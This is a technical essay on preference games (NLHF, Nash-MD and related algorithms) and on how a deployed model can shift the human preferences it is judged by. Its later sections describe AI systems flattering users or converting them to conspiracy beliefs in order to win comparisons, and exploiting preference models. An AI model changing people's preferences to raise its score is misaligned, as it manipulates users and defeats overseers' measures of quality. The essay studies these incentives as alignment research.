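# Preference games and human preferences that the model can change

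## Preference games and the comparison function they optimise

A preference game is a mathematical contest between two language models. Both respond to the same prompt, and a person picks the response they like better. A model's payoff is the probability that the person picks its response. In training, researchers use the game to aim for the model that no rival beats more than half the time. The idea grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fit chat assistants and summarisers to human tastes. RLHF assumes that a single number per response can express what people like. Preference games drop that assumption but still assume that people's comparisons stay the same whatever the model does. A deployed assistant talks to people for months and may change what they like. If it does, it is no longer obvious which model is best by this standard.

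### RLHF and its one number per response

RLHF starts with raters, who see a prompt x and two responses and choose the better one. A developer then trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response y and outputs a number r(x, y), so that differences between the numbers predict the raters' choices. The usual link from numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

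P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers y to y' given x. Much as with chess ratings, this probability depends on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when y's reward is one point higher, and about 88% when it is two points higher.

Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The algorithm raises the expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy, μ. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, set out the standard solution:

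π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

τ sets the size of the penalty. When τ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses. The first person ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, the second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which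 is impossible.

What does a reward model do with such data? Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If raters see every pair equally often, each response in the cycle wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split for pairs on which people in fact divide two to one. (Psychologists have long studied whether single individuals hold cyclic preferences too. The example doesn't depend on the answer, since a crowd of consistent people is enough.)

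### The comparison function and the game

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which works directly with comparisons instead of scores. It uses the comparison function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a person chosen at random from a population prefers response y to response y' given prompt x. A preference model is a network trained to estimate this probability. It takes the prompt and both responses together as input, and the developer trains it on the same pairwise judgements that a reward model would use. Munos and colleagues expect this estimate to depend less than a reward model does on which policy wrote the training responses.

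The theory asks only one thing of the comparison function, antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x)

If 70% of people prefer y to y', then 30% prefer y' to y. A response compared with itself therefore scores exactly 1/2.

To compare two policies, draw a prompt, draw one response from each policy, and take the average:

P(π ≻ π') = average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, with y drawn from π and y' from π'

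NLHF then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The inner minimum is the lowest value of P(π ≻ π') that any opponent π' can achieve against a given π. The outer maximum selects the π for which this lowest value is highest. This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. One player gets P(π ≻ π') and the other gets P(π' ≻ π), which by antisymmetry is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

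An equilibrium exists because policies can randomise. In the cycle above, any policy that always gives the same response loses two times in three to some other response. But a policy can assign probabilities to several responses, and when there are finitely many possible responses, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the order of the max and the min then makes no difference, and some pair of policies attains the common value. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching policy alone.

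The value of the game is 1/2. Whatever π the first player picks, the second can copy it and hold the payoff to P(π ≻ π) = 1/2, so the value is at most 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the second player commits first. The first player can then copy the second player's choice, so the value is at least 1/2.

An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can guarantee a higher win rate, because every policy ties with its own copy. An equilibrium policy may still beat most rivals by a wide margin. Where one response beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) trace this solution concept to a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues, who called such a policy a von Neumann winner.

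### A small equilibrium worked out

Munos and colleagues also describe a population with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses and is indifferent on the rest. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Suppose the types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. Then y₂ beats y₁ with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

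| Probability that the row beats the column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| y₂ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| y₃ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium gives the responses probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. In a cycle like this one, it uses all three and must score 1/2 against each. Against y₁, this means 0.5p₁ + 0.6p₂ + 0.3p₃ = 0.5. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can subtract 0.5 from every coefficient and from the right-hand side, which leaves 0.1p₂ − 0.2p₃ = 0, or p₂ = 2p₃. The same step for y₂ gives p₁ = 2p₃. The equilibrium is therefore (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and its score against y₃ is also 0.28 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.5.

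A reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair would rank y₁ first, because y₁ has the highest average win rate (0.53, against 0.50 for y₃ and 0.47 for y₂). Maximising reward would return y₁ every time, although 60% of people prefer y₂ to it. If types 2 and 3 stay equal in number and type 1 grows from just under a third of the population to just over, the highest-reward response also switches from y₁ to y₂, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences.

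That is a fair comparison with a policy that gives everyone the same answer, but the equilibrium is not proportional representation. In the table, y₂ gets probability 0.4 although only the 20% of people in type 1 ever favour it, and y₃ gets 0.2 although the 40% in type 3 favour it most. The equilibrium weights make the policy hard to beat, but they needn't match the size of any group.

### The KL penalty

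In practice developers don't want the unrestricted equilibrium. A preference model is most accurate on responses like those it has seen, and the starting model may have known safe behaviour that is worth keeping. NLHF therefore borrows the charge that RLHF uses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that μ would rarely give. The regularised game charges both players:

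P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ)

The game is still symmetric and its value is still 1/2. What the penalty adds is uniqueness, since Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues write that equilibrium in a form that invites comparison with RLHF:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ)

The win rate against the equilibrium policy itself replaces the reward. The penalty for departing from the reference policy can be weak. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used in their experiment, raising a response's win rate by one percentage point multiplies its probability relative to the reference policy by about 3.5.

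The regularised equilibrium π* is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the comparisons in the original game. By definition, a rival π' can beat it with probability at most 1/2 + τ·(KL(π', μ) − KL(π*, μ)), so only rivals further than π* from the reference policy μ can win a majority.

Restricting the policy can also make the reward objective and the preference objective favour different policies, even where Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues show this with rewards of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. Suppose a policy must give y₁ exactly twice the probability of y₂, a hard constraint that stands in for a strong penalty. Mixing y₁ and y₂ in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always answering y₃. But y₃ beats the mixture with probability 50/99. The average reward includes the full size of y₂'s lead, whereas in a preference game a larger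 lead adds little once a win is nearly certain.

### Nash-MD

The obvious way to find an equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy competes with a copy of itself and shifts probability towards whatever wins. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep cycling too. When it leans towards y₁ in the table above, y₂ gains, then y₃, then y₁ again. For many such algorithms, the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. The average is nearly useless for language models, because running it would mean storing and sampling from every past version. Developers therefore need last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy is itself close to the equilibrium.

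Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, gets this by changing the opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that take small improving steps and pay for the distance moved.) At step t, with step size η, the algorithm first blends the current policy πₜ with the reference policy:

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, an average of log-probabilities. A response that either policy considers very unlikely stays unlikely in the blend. The algorithm then works out how often each response would beat the blend, P(y ≻ mₜ), and reweights the blend accordingly:

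πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mₜ))

The update shifts probability towards responses that beat the blend more often, and the next step starts from πₜ₊₁. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game also starts from the blend, and differs only in measuring wins against the current policy πₜ.

Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*, πₜ) + 2η²

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. The proof leans on the value of the game. Since π* scores at least 1/2 against any opponent, the blend included, the term that could push the policy away from π* is never positive. With step sizes that shrink over time, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This is a guarantee for the last policy, though not always a tight one: at τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the settings of the experiment below, the bound is about 12.5. An average log-ratio of that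 size corresponds to probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 250,000.

The theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for every possible response, and exact knowledge of every win rate. The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, samples instead. For each prompt it draws y from the current policy and y' from the blend, asks the preference model for P(y ≻ y' | x), and moves the log-probability of y up or down in proportion to

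P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))

The practical version takes one gradient step where the theory solves a whole optimisation problem. It blends the two policies token by token, which doesn't give quite the same distribution as the theory's blend, and a separate parameter β sets the reference policy's share. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 it trains only against the fixed starting model. The convergence proof doesn't apply to this version, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

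### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, along with a reward model of the same size. The preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of high-confidence test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. A smaller model, fine-tuned on example summaries, was both the starting point for every policy and the reference policy. Each method then ran for 10,000 steps.

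To compare the results, the team prompted PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to act as an expert rater and choose between two summaries. Each figure below comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Policy | Wins over starting model | Wins over RLHF | Wins over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
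| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Trained only against starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The best policy, at β = 0.125, beat each of the other thirteen models in the full comparison. Its lead over RLHF is real by this judge, but at β = 0.25 the lead falls within the margin of error, and nothing in the theory explains why that value should do worse than the values on either side of it. No human compared the final summaries. The RLHF baseline used a different learned model and a different penalty, and Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that one method is superior. The experiment also doesn't test the situation that motivates the game, because one policy beat all the rest and so there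 was no cycle at the top of the ranking for an equilibrium to resolve.

The policy in the last row was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it beat that model less often than any other policy in the table did. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy overfitted to the preference model against one particular opponent. Insufficient training is at least as good an explanation, because an overfitted policy should do well on the measure it was trained on. This policy's regularised score against the starting model, computed with the training preference model, was 0.933, lower than the 0.986 reached by the policy at β = 0.125.

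### Faster routes to the same equilibrium

Most work in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to reach the equilibrium faster and more stably. The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. The distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, whereas the Nash-MD bound falls only as 1/T. Tiapkin and colleagues use a proximal-point method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy. This penalty stabilises each round of training, and because the copy keeps moving with the policy, training still ends at the equilibrium of the original regularised game. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the KL penalty and still prove fast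 last-iterate convergence, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding for language, since most strings of words lose to almost any alternative. For games with a modest number of options, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) achieves the best possible convergence rate up to logarithmic factors. Other researchers have extended the game to whole conversations and to players who move one after the other.

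The practical gains are moderate. Zhou and colleagues used a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model in place of human judgement, and the extragradient policies beat the Nash-MD ones 53% to 56% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox, the practical version of the proximal method, with a larger language model as the judge. It won 56% of comparisons with the self-play method Online IPO and 53% with an online form of DPO. They left out Nash-MD and the extragradient method because each configuration would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours.

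Zhou and colleagues also report what they call non-transitive behaviour, in which one method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head. Both methods beat the reference policy, so this isn't a cycle. It also isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2 from the earlier example produce the same pattern. Against a rival that always answers y₂, the mixture wins 23% of the time and y₃ wins 18%, but y₃ still beats the mixture.

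All these algorithms treat the comparison function as one fixed table of probabilities. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) is a partial exception, because its training method lets the preference model change from round to round. Its convergence theorem requires those changes to shrink towards zero fast enough for the game to approach a fixed one.

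## What it means for the comparison function to be fixed, and how that can fail

The comparison function P(y ≻ y' | x) depends only on the prompt x and the two responses, y and y'. The theory holds constant anything else that might affect the judgement, so the probability doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, the round of training, earlier turns of a conversation (unless the prompt includes them), or which model people have been using. The proofs need some of these assumptions, while the others only keep the theory simple.

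### Which kinds of constancy the proofs need

The minimax proof that an equilibrium exists relies on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, which it is because neither policy can change the table of comparisons. The KL penalty then makes the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this is why the regularised game has only one equilibrium.

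If a policy can change the table, the win rate is no longer linear. Suppose that 40% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ at first, but that they warm to y₁ the more often they meet it. Say the share is 0.4 + 0.2p when the first player gives y₁ with probability p. Against an opponent that always answers y₂, the first player's win rate is

p(0.4 + 0.2p) + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.1p + 0.2p²

If the share stayed at 40%, the win rate would be 0.5 − 0.1p, so it would be best never to give y₁. With the shift, always giving y₁ is best and wins 60% of the time. The payoff now curves upwards in p, so it isn't concave and the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

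Judges might also favour a response because they know which company's model wrote it. A developer can prevent that by hiding the source, but the effects of a model that the judges have already used for months are much harder to undo.

Whether those effects undermine the proofs depends on which model caused them. If an older model stays in use throughout training, it may have shaped people's preferences, but the table is still constant while the algorithm runs, so every theorem holds. The result is an equilibrium for the preferences people have under the older model. Once the developer releases the new policy, those preferences may change again, in which case the guarantee of winning at least half the time applies to an outdated table. Assuming that the table is constant across deployed models is therefore only a modelling choice while the deployed model is separate from the players, but the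 proofs require it when the policy a player chooses is also the one people will live with.

Keeping the comparison function constant across training rounds matters for convergence to an equilibrium, but not for the equilibrium's existence. Every step of the Nash-MD proof relies on the equilibrium policy at least tying with the current opponent. This is guaranteed only if the same comparison function defines the equilibrium and drives the update. If the function changed between rounds, each update would have a different equilibrium as its target.

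Dynamic self-play, the method in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tolerates changes between rounds as long as they fade. It splits the log-odds of each comparison into a ranking part, s_T, which comes from one score per response, and a cyclic part, s_C. In round t the policy trains on

s_t = (1 + λ/√t)·s_T + (1 − λ/√t)·s_C

With λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the first round doubles the ranking part and drops the cyclic part. By round 100 the weights would be 1.1 and 0.9. The paper calls this a "time-varying game", but the developer chooses the schedule in advance, and people's preferences don't change. The guarantee covers only the average of all the policies from training. The paper reports results up to the third iteration. If each iteration is one round, the third still used weights of about 1.58 and 0.42.

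Earlier turns of a conversation are easier to accommodate, because the prompt x can contain the whole transcript. But the one-shot theory then also needs the distribution of prompts to be fixed, and in a real conversation the policy's first reply affects the second prompt. Methods that compare whole conversations, such as the MTPO algorithm that Munos and colleagues discuss, deal with this. They still assume that a judge would compare the same two transcripts in the same way whichever model was in use. This assumption can fail because what a user absorbed from a conversation last month may affect their judgment today, and today's transcript doesn't record it.

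During training, most of these methods query an already trained preference model instead of people. The model's weights don't change, so its comparisons are fixed by construction, but the human judgements it estimates may still change.

### What "essentially invariant" covers

Munos and colleagues write that a preference model "remains essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data. This claim is about which responses the raters saw, so it doesn't imply protection against changes in the raters' preferences.

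A reward model does depend on how often each response is sampled. In the earlier three-person cycle, where each majority was two to one, the responses got equal scores because raters saw every pair equally often. If y₃ instead makes up 60% of the sampled responses and the others 20% each, the average win rates become 43% for y₁, 57% for y₂ and 50% for y₃. The reward model now ranks y₂ first because y₂ beats the most frequently sampled response. A preference model takes both responses as input and can learn the two-thirds win rate for each pair under either sampling scheme.

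With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best prediction for a pair of responses y and y' is the probability that a random person Z, drawn from a population ν, prefers y to y'. This probability doesn't depend on how often the pair appeared in the data, as long as it appeared at all. Munos and colleagues add that a real network with finite data will still be less accurate on rare responses. But the derivation keeps ν fixed throughout, so it doesn't cover the case where the people in ν have changed.

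The distinction matters for a recommendation that Munos and colleagues draw from the claim. They suggest that a developer who goes through several cycles of collecting data and training can keep the preference model and add new comparisons, whereas a reward model must be completely relearned. Suppose 70% of people preferred y to y' before a model's release and 40% do afterwards. A preference model trained on equal numbers of old and new comparisons would learn 55%, which is wrong for both periods.

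Reward hacking means that a system scores highly without doing what its designers intended. Munos and colleagues say that optimising preferences directly, instead of a learned scalar reward, has the potential to avoid it. That is plausible for errors that arise because one number per response can't express the preferences. But a learned preference model is still an approximation, and a policy can exploit its mistakes too. Even a perfect preference model wouldn't prevent a policy from winning comparisons by teaching people to like its answers, because the model would correctly predict that people prefer them.

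### Influence and the things that resemble it

Influence is a change in the comparison function that the model's behaviour causes, whether or not people welcome the change. Several other problems produce data that looks like influence.

| Phenomenon | Example | Can a preference game deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive preferences | Someone prefers flat A to B for its price, B to C for its size, and C to A for its location | Yes, by mixing responses |
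| Disagreement | 60% of readers want short summaries and 40% want long ones | Yes, by majority: without a KL penalty, everyone gets short ones |
| Drift | After a food-poisoning scare, people prefer more cautious recipes | No, old and new comparisons go into one table |
| Changed beliefs | An employee marks down an answer on learning that it was out of date | Only if the prompt supplies the missing fact |
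| Error in the preference model | The network favours long answers although raters don't | No, though the KL penalty limits the damage |
| Influence | After months of flattering answers, users find plain ones cold | No, and it may reward the policy |

Preference games were designed to handle intransitivity and disagreement. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites observations of intransitive choices in human data and says that Nash learning makes no structural assumptions about preferences. The numbers in the preference table can indeed form any antisymmetric pattern, but they must stay fixed. For disagreement, *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes how Nash learning on a population's comparisons emulates a voting rule known as maximal lotteries, which picks a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats on average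 in pairwise majority comparisons. This settles how to combine the conflicting opinions people already hold, but doesn't address where those opinions came from.

Changed beliefs are the hardest to separate from changed preferences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation and rate it again after a related email arrived. Eight participants used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Participants changed 40 trust ratings, 32 of them downwards. Trust was the only one of five dimensions with a p-value below 0.05 (0.045), which is weak evidence from eight people. One case, though, clearly shows how a changed belief can alter a judgement. A participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy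 before a colleague explained that the policy no longer applied. She presumably wanted a correct answer both times, and only her information changed. A comparison collected straight after the conversation would have recorded her mistaken verdict.

In that case a colleague corrected the belief, so the change didn't come from the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot had corrected itself, the change would have come from its influence, and she would probably have been glad of it.

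Drift and influence can produce identical records of people's preferences before and after a change. To tell them apart, a researcher has to estimate what people would have preferred without the model, for instance from a similar group that never used it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for shifts caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. In its example, a content recommender can score better by predicting more accurately or by changing its mix of users to people who are easier to predict. It could do this by driving away people with unusual tastes. The comparison function for the remaining users would then differ from the original one, even if no individual's preferences had changed.

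Errors in the preference model are easier to identify, at least in principle, than the policy's influence on people's preferences. If a developer collects new comparisons from the same population and people disagree with the preference model, the model is wrong. New comparisons won't expose influence in the same way, because people really do now prefer the answers that the policy gives.

### Discounting old comparisons

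Drift does have a remedy. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to preferences that change over time. They let the Bradley-Terry reward depend on the date t of each comparison and aim for the reward at the present time T. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

loss = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is τ times the difference between log(π/μ) for the response the rater chose and log(π/μ) for the one the rater rejected. Ordinary DPO uses the same loss without the factor in γ. With γ = 0.95, a comparison made 14 steps before the latest one counts about half as much, and one made 90 steps before counts about 1% as much.

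Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the gap in present-day reward between the trained policy and the best one. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

d · √B · n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that describe a response, n is the number of comparisons, and B is a limit on the total distance that the true preference parameters travel. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to normalisation, and assumes that B is known and that every period supplies enough data. Change is expensive under this bound. With constant preferences, comparable bounds shrink as n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves them. Here it takes sixteen times the data.

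The theory also gives a formula for the recommended discount, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). In a synthetic test with eight features (d = 8) and 100 time steps (T = 100), the preferences rotated by a quarter turn during the middle third. The parameters moved a distance of about 3.14 (B), so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94. Son and colleagues found that any value from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%, while ordinary DPO did worse.

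They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open language model from Meta, on data with artificial drift. In one test, answers to survey questions moved gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for methods that ignore time. In other tests, the source of the labels switched abruptly from one automated judge to another. When the switch came late and most labels flipped, the discounted method's advantage reached 20 percentage points. When 70% or fewer of the labels flipped, the methods did about equally well. Adding the date to the prompt and running ordinary DPO barely helped.

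These experiments show that discounting works when preferences change independently of the model. All the drift was simulated, though, and for one dataset the formula for γ used the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The experiments also measured how well a policy's implied rewards predict choices between existing responses, so the results don't show whether people would like what the policy writes.

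### When the model caused the change

Son and colleagues attribute preference drift to external causes such as new information, demographic change and cultural trends. They train on a fixed dataset, release a model that no longer learns, and say that present preferences matter most. If an earlier model produced those preferences, discounting older comparisons gives the most weight to the ones that model has affected most.

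Suppose raters compare a plain answer with a flattering one over 100 time steps, with equal numbers at each step. For the first 60 steps, 70% prefer the plain answer. A developer then releases a flattering model, and for the last 40 steps only 40% prefer the plain answer. Without discounting, the plain answer wins 58% of the pooled comparisons. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first 60 steps carry only about 12% of the total weight, and the flattering answer wins with 56% of the weighted comparisons. Discounting has removed most of the weight from the only comparisons that show what people liked before the model reached them.

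The regret bound gives no warning. It treats the amount of change as a property of the environment, and it compares the trained policy with the best policy for people as they are at time T. A system that had moved everyone's taste towards its own output could have zero regret. (Dynamic Reward MDPs, decision models in which a system's actions can alter a person's reward function, make this effect explicit.)

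Retraining can then amplify the change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on the picks, and users' tastes move part of the way towards the new model's average output. This isn't a preference game, and Wei and colleagues assume that tastes move this way. When all the training data come from users' picks, any possible output can be an end state, in which the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it. If the model and its users start close enough to one of these states, they converge to it, provided no other output has the same features. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Training only on the latest picks resembles a discount so steep that nothing from earlier rounds counts.

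If the developer instead mixes in enough data from a fixed reference source at each round, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. This is a reason to keep old data, but users' tastes can still change. Under the update rule, users' preferences stop changing only when they equal the average features of the model's output, so the reference data affect what the model ends up producing, and users still end up liking it.

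Older comparisons are not always the right ones to trust. If a model has taught people to spot bad arguments, their newer judgements are probably better. We can't tell which judgements to trust from the dates of the comparisons alone, because the dates don't show why people changed their minds or whether they are glad they did.

### The case for treating comparisons as fixed

The best defence of assuming a fixed comparison function is that raters and users can be different people. A paid rater compares two answers to someone else's question. The rater doesn't rely on the model for months, so has little chance to grow fond of it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe standard RLHF judgements as quick, local comparisons, largely detached from later use. They see this as a weakness because raters never find out whether the advice worked. But the same detachment helps keep the comparison function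 constant.

Seeing two answers side by side also helps, because a false claim is easier to notice next to an answer that contradicts it. Some answers will still win by charm or false confidence, but that effect comes from the two texts themselves. If a fresh rater would respond to the same pair in the same way, the comparison function hasn't changed, even if the judgement is poor. A preference game can therefore have a fixed comparison function that rewards persuasive writing.

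The defence holds when the raters have had little contact with the deployed model or its close relatives, when the developer doesn't show them so many outputs that their standards adapt, and when users' own ratings stay out of the training data. It is strongest for a single training run on comparisons that the developer collected before release. It weakens with each further round, especially if the raters use chatbots themselves or live among people who do. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions on the topic they are writing about.

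Raters' answers also depend on how the developer asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question can shift people's stated preferences, although the effect was statistically significant in only some of the settings tested. A developer who wants comparable data across rounds therefore has to keep both the raters and the wording of the question the same.

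Even when the defence succeeds, it applies only to the raters' preferences. Changing users does not improve the training objective of a policy trained this way, because users' later opinions are not part of that objective. The policy may still change users if answers that raters like at first sight happen to have that effect over months of use. The defence isn't available to a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings or on users' choices between two answers, because the judges are then the people the model has been talking to.

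## When an objective rewards changing what people prefer

If the people who judge a model also talk to it, the model can raise its score by changing what they prefer. Whether this raises the score depends on whether the model is judged by people's preferences before the change, at each moment, or at the end. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a decision model that separates these cases. It uses reward functions, but most of it also applies to pairwise comparisons.

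### The Dynamic Reward MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system observes a state s and takes an action a. The world moves to a new state s', with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s'). The same reward function scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions instead, and the system's actions can affect which of them the person holds. Its parts are:

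- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state and next cognitive state
- R_θ(s, a, s'), one reward function for each cognitive state θ

A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything about them that affects how they would score an action, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change of reward, but existing methods of learning rewards from feedback can't cleanly separate the two, so θ covers both. Roughly, R_θ is what the best available method would learn from a person in state θ. R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that would happen while the person was in another state, so someone can object today to what a system would do to them after they had changed.

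One could also make θ part of the ordinary state and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, provided each state records everything that has happened so far. But someone still has to choose the scoring rule, and that choice determines which changes in the person raise the score.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

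In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook, which is also where he starts. His rewards are:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

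The best policy according to the first row is never to show Bob conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer, while the best policy according to the second is always to show them, even if he has stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, as is the case here.

Carroll and colleagues use the same table for another example, in which Diana is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana hates the nudges when she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired again. Many people who would protect the original Bob from conversion would let the trainer nudge Diana. The two problems have identical states, actions, transitions and rewards, so a rule that uses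 only these can't protect the original Bob and also favour the energised Diana. A definition of influence therefore has to leave open whether the influence is good.

### Defining influence and an incentive for it

People change anyway, so influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states under π₀. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

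Pr(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ Pr(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If at least one optimal policy lets the person's preferences evolve naturally, the objective creates no such incentive in this sense.

The baseline includes any drift in people's preferences that would happen without the system. If Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, a policy that lets this happen doesn't influence him, but one that prevents it does. The baseline is hard to define in practice. Researchers who study social media have compared ranking algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. For a chat assistant, the baseline might be no assistant, last year's assistant or a search engine, and a policy could count as influencing people relative to one of these but not another.

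### Rewards as felt at each moment

The real-time objective scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

U_RT = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Over H steps, doing nothing gets a total reward of 10H from Bob. Always showing him conspiracy theories gets −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200. This is larger than 10H when H is at least 3.

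The final-self objective uses the last cognitive state, θ_H, to score the whole history:

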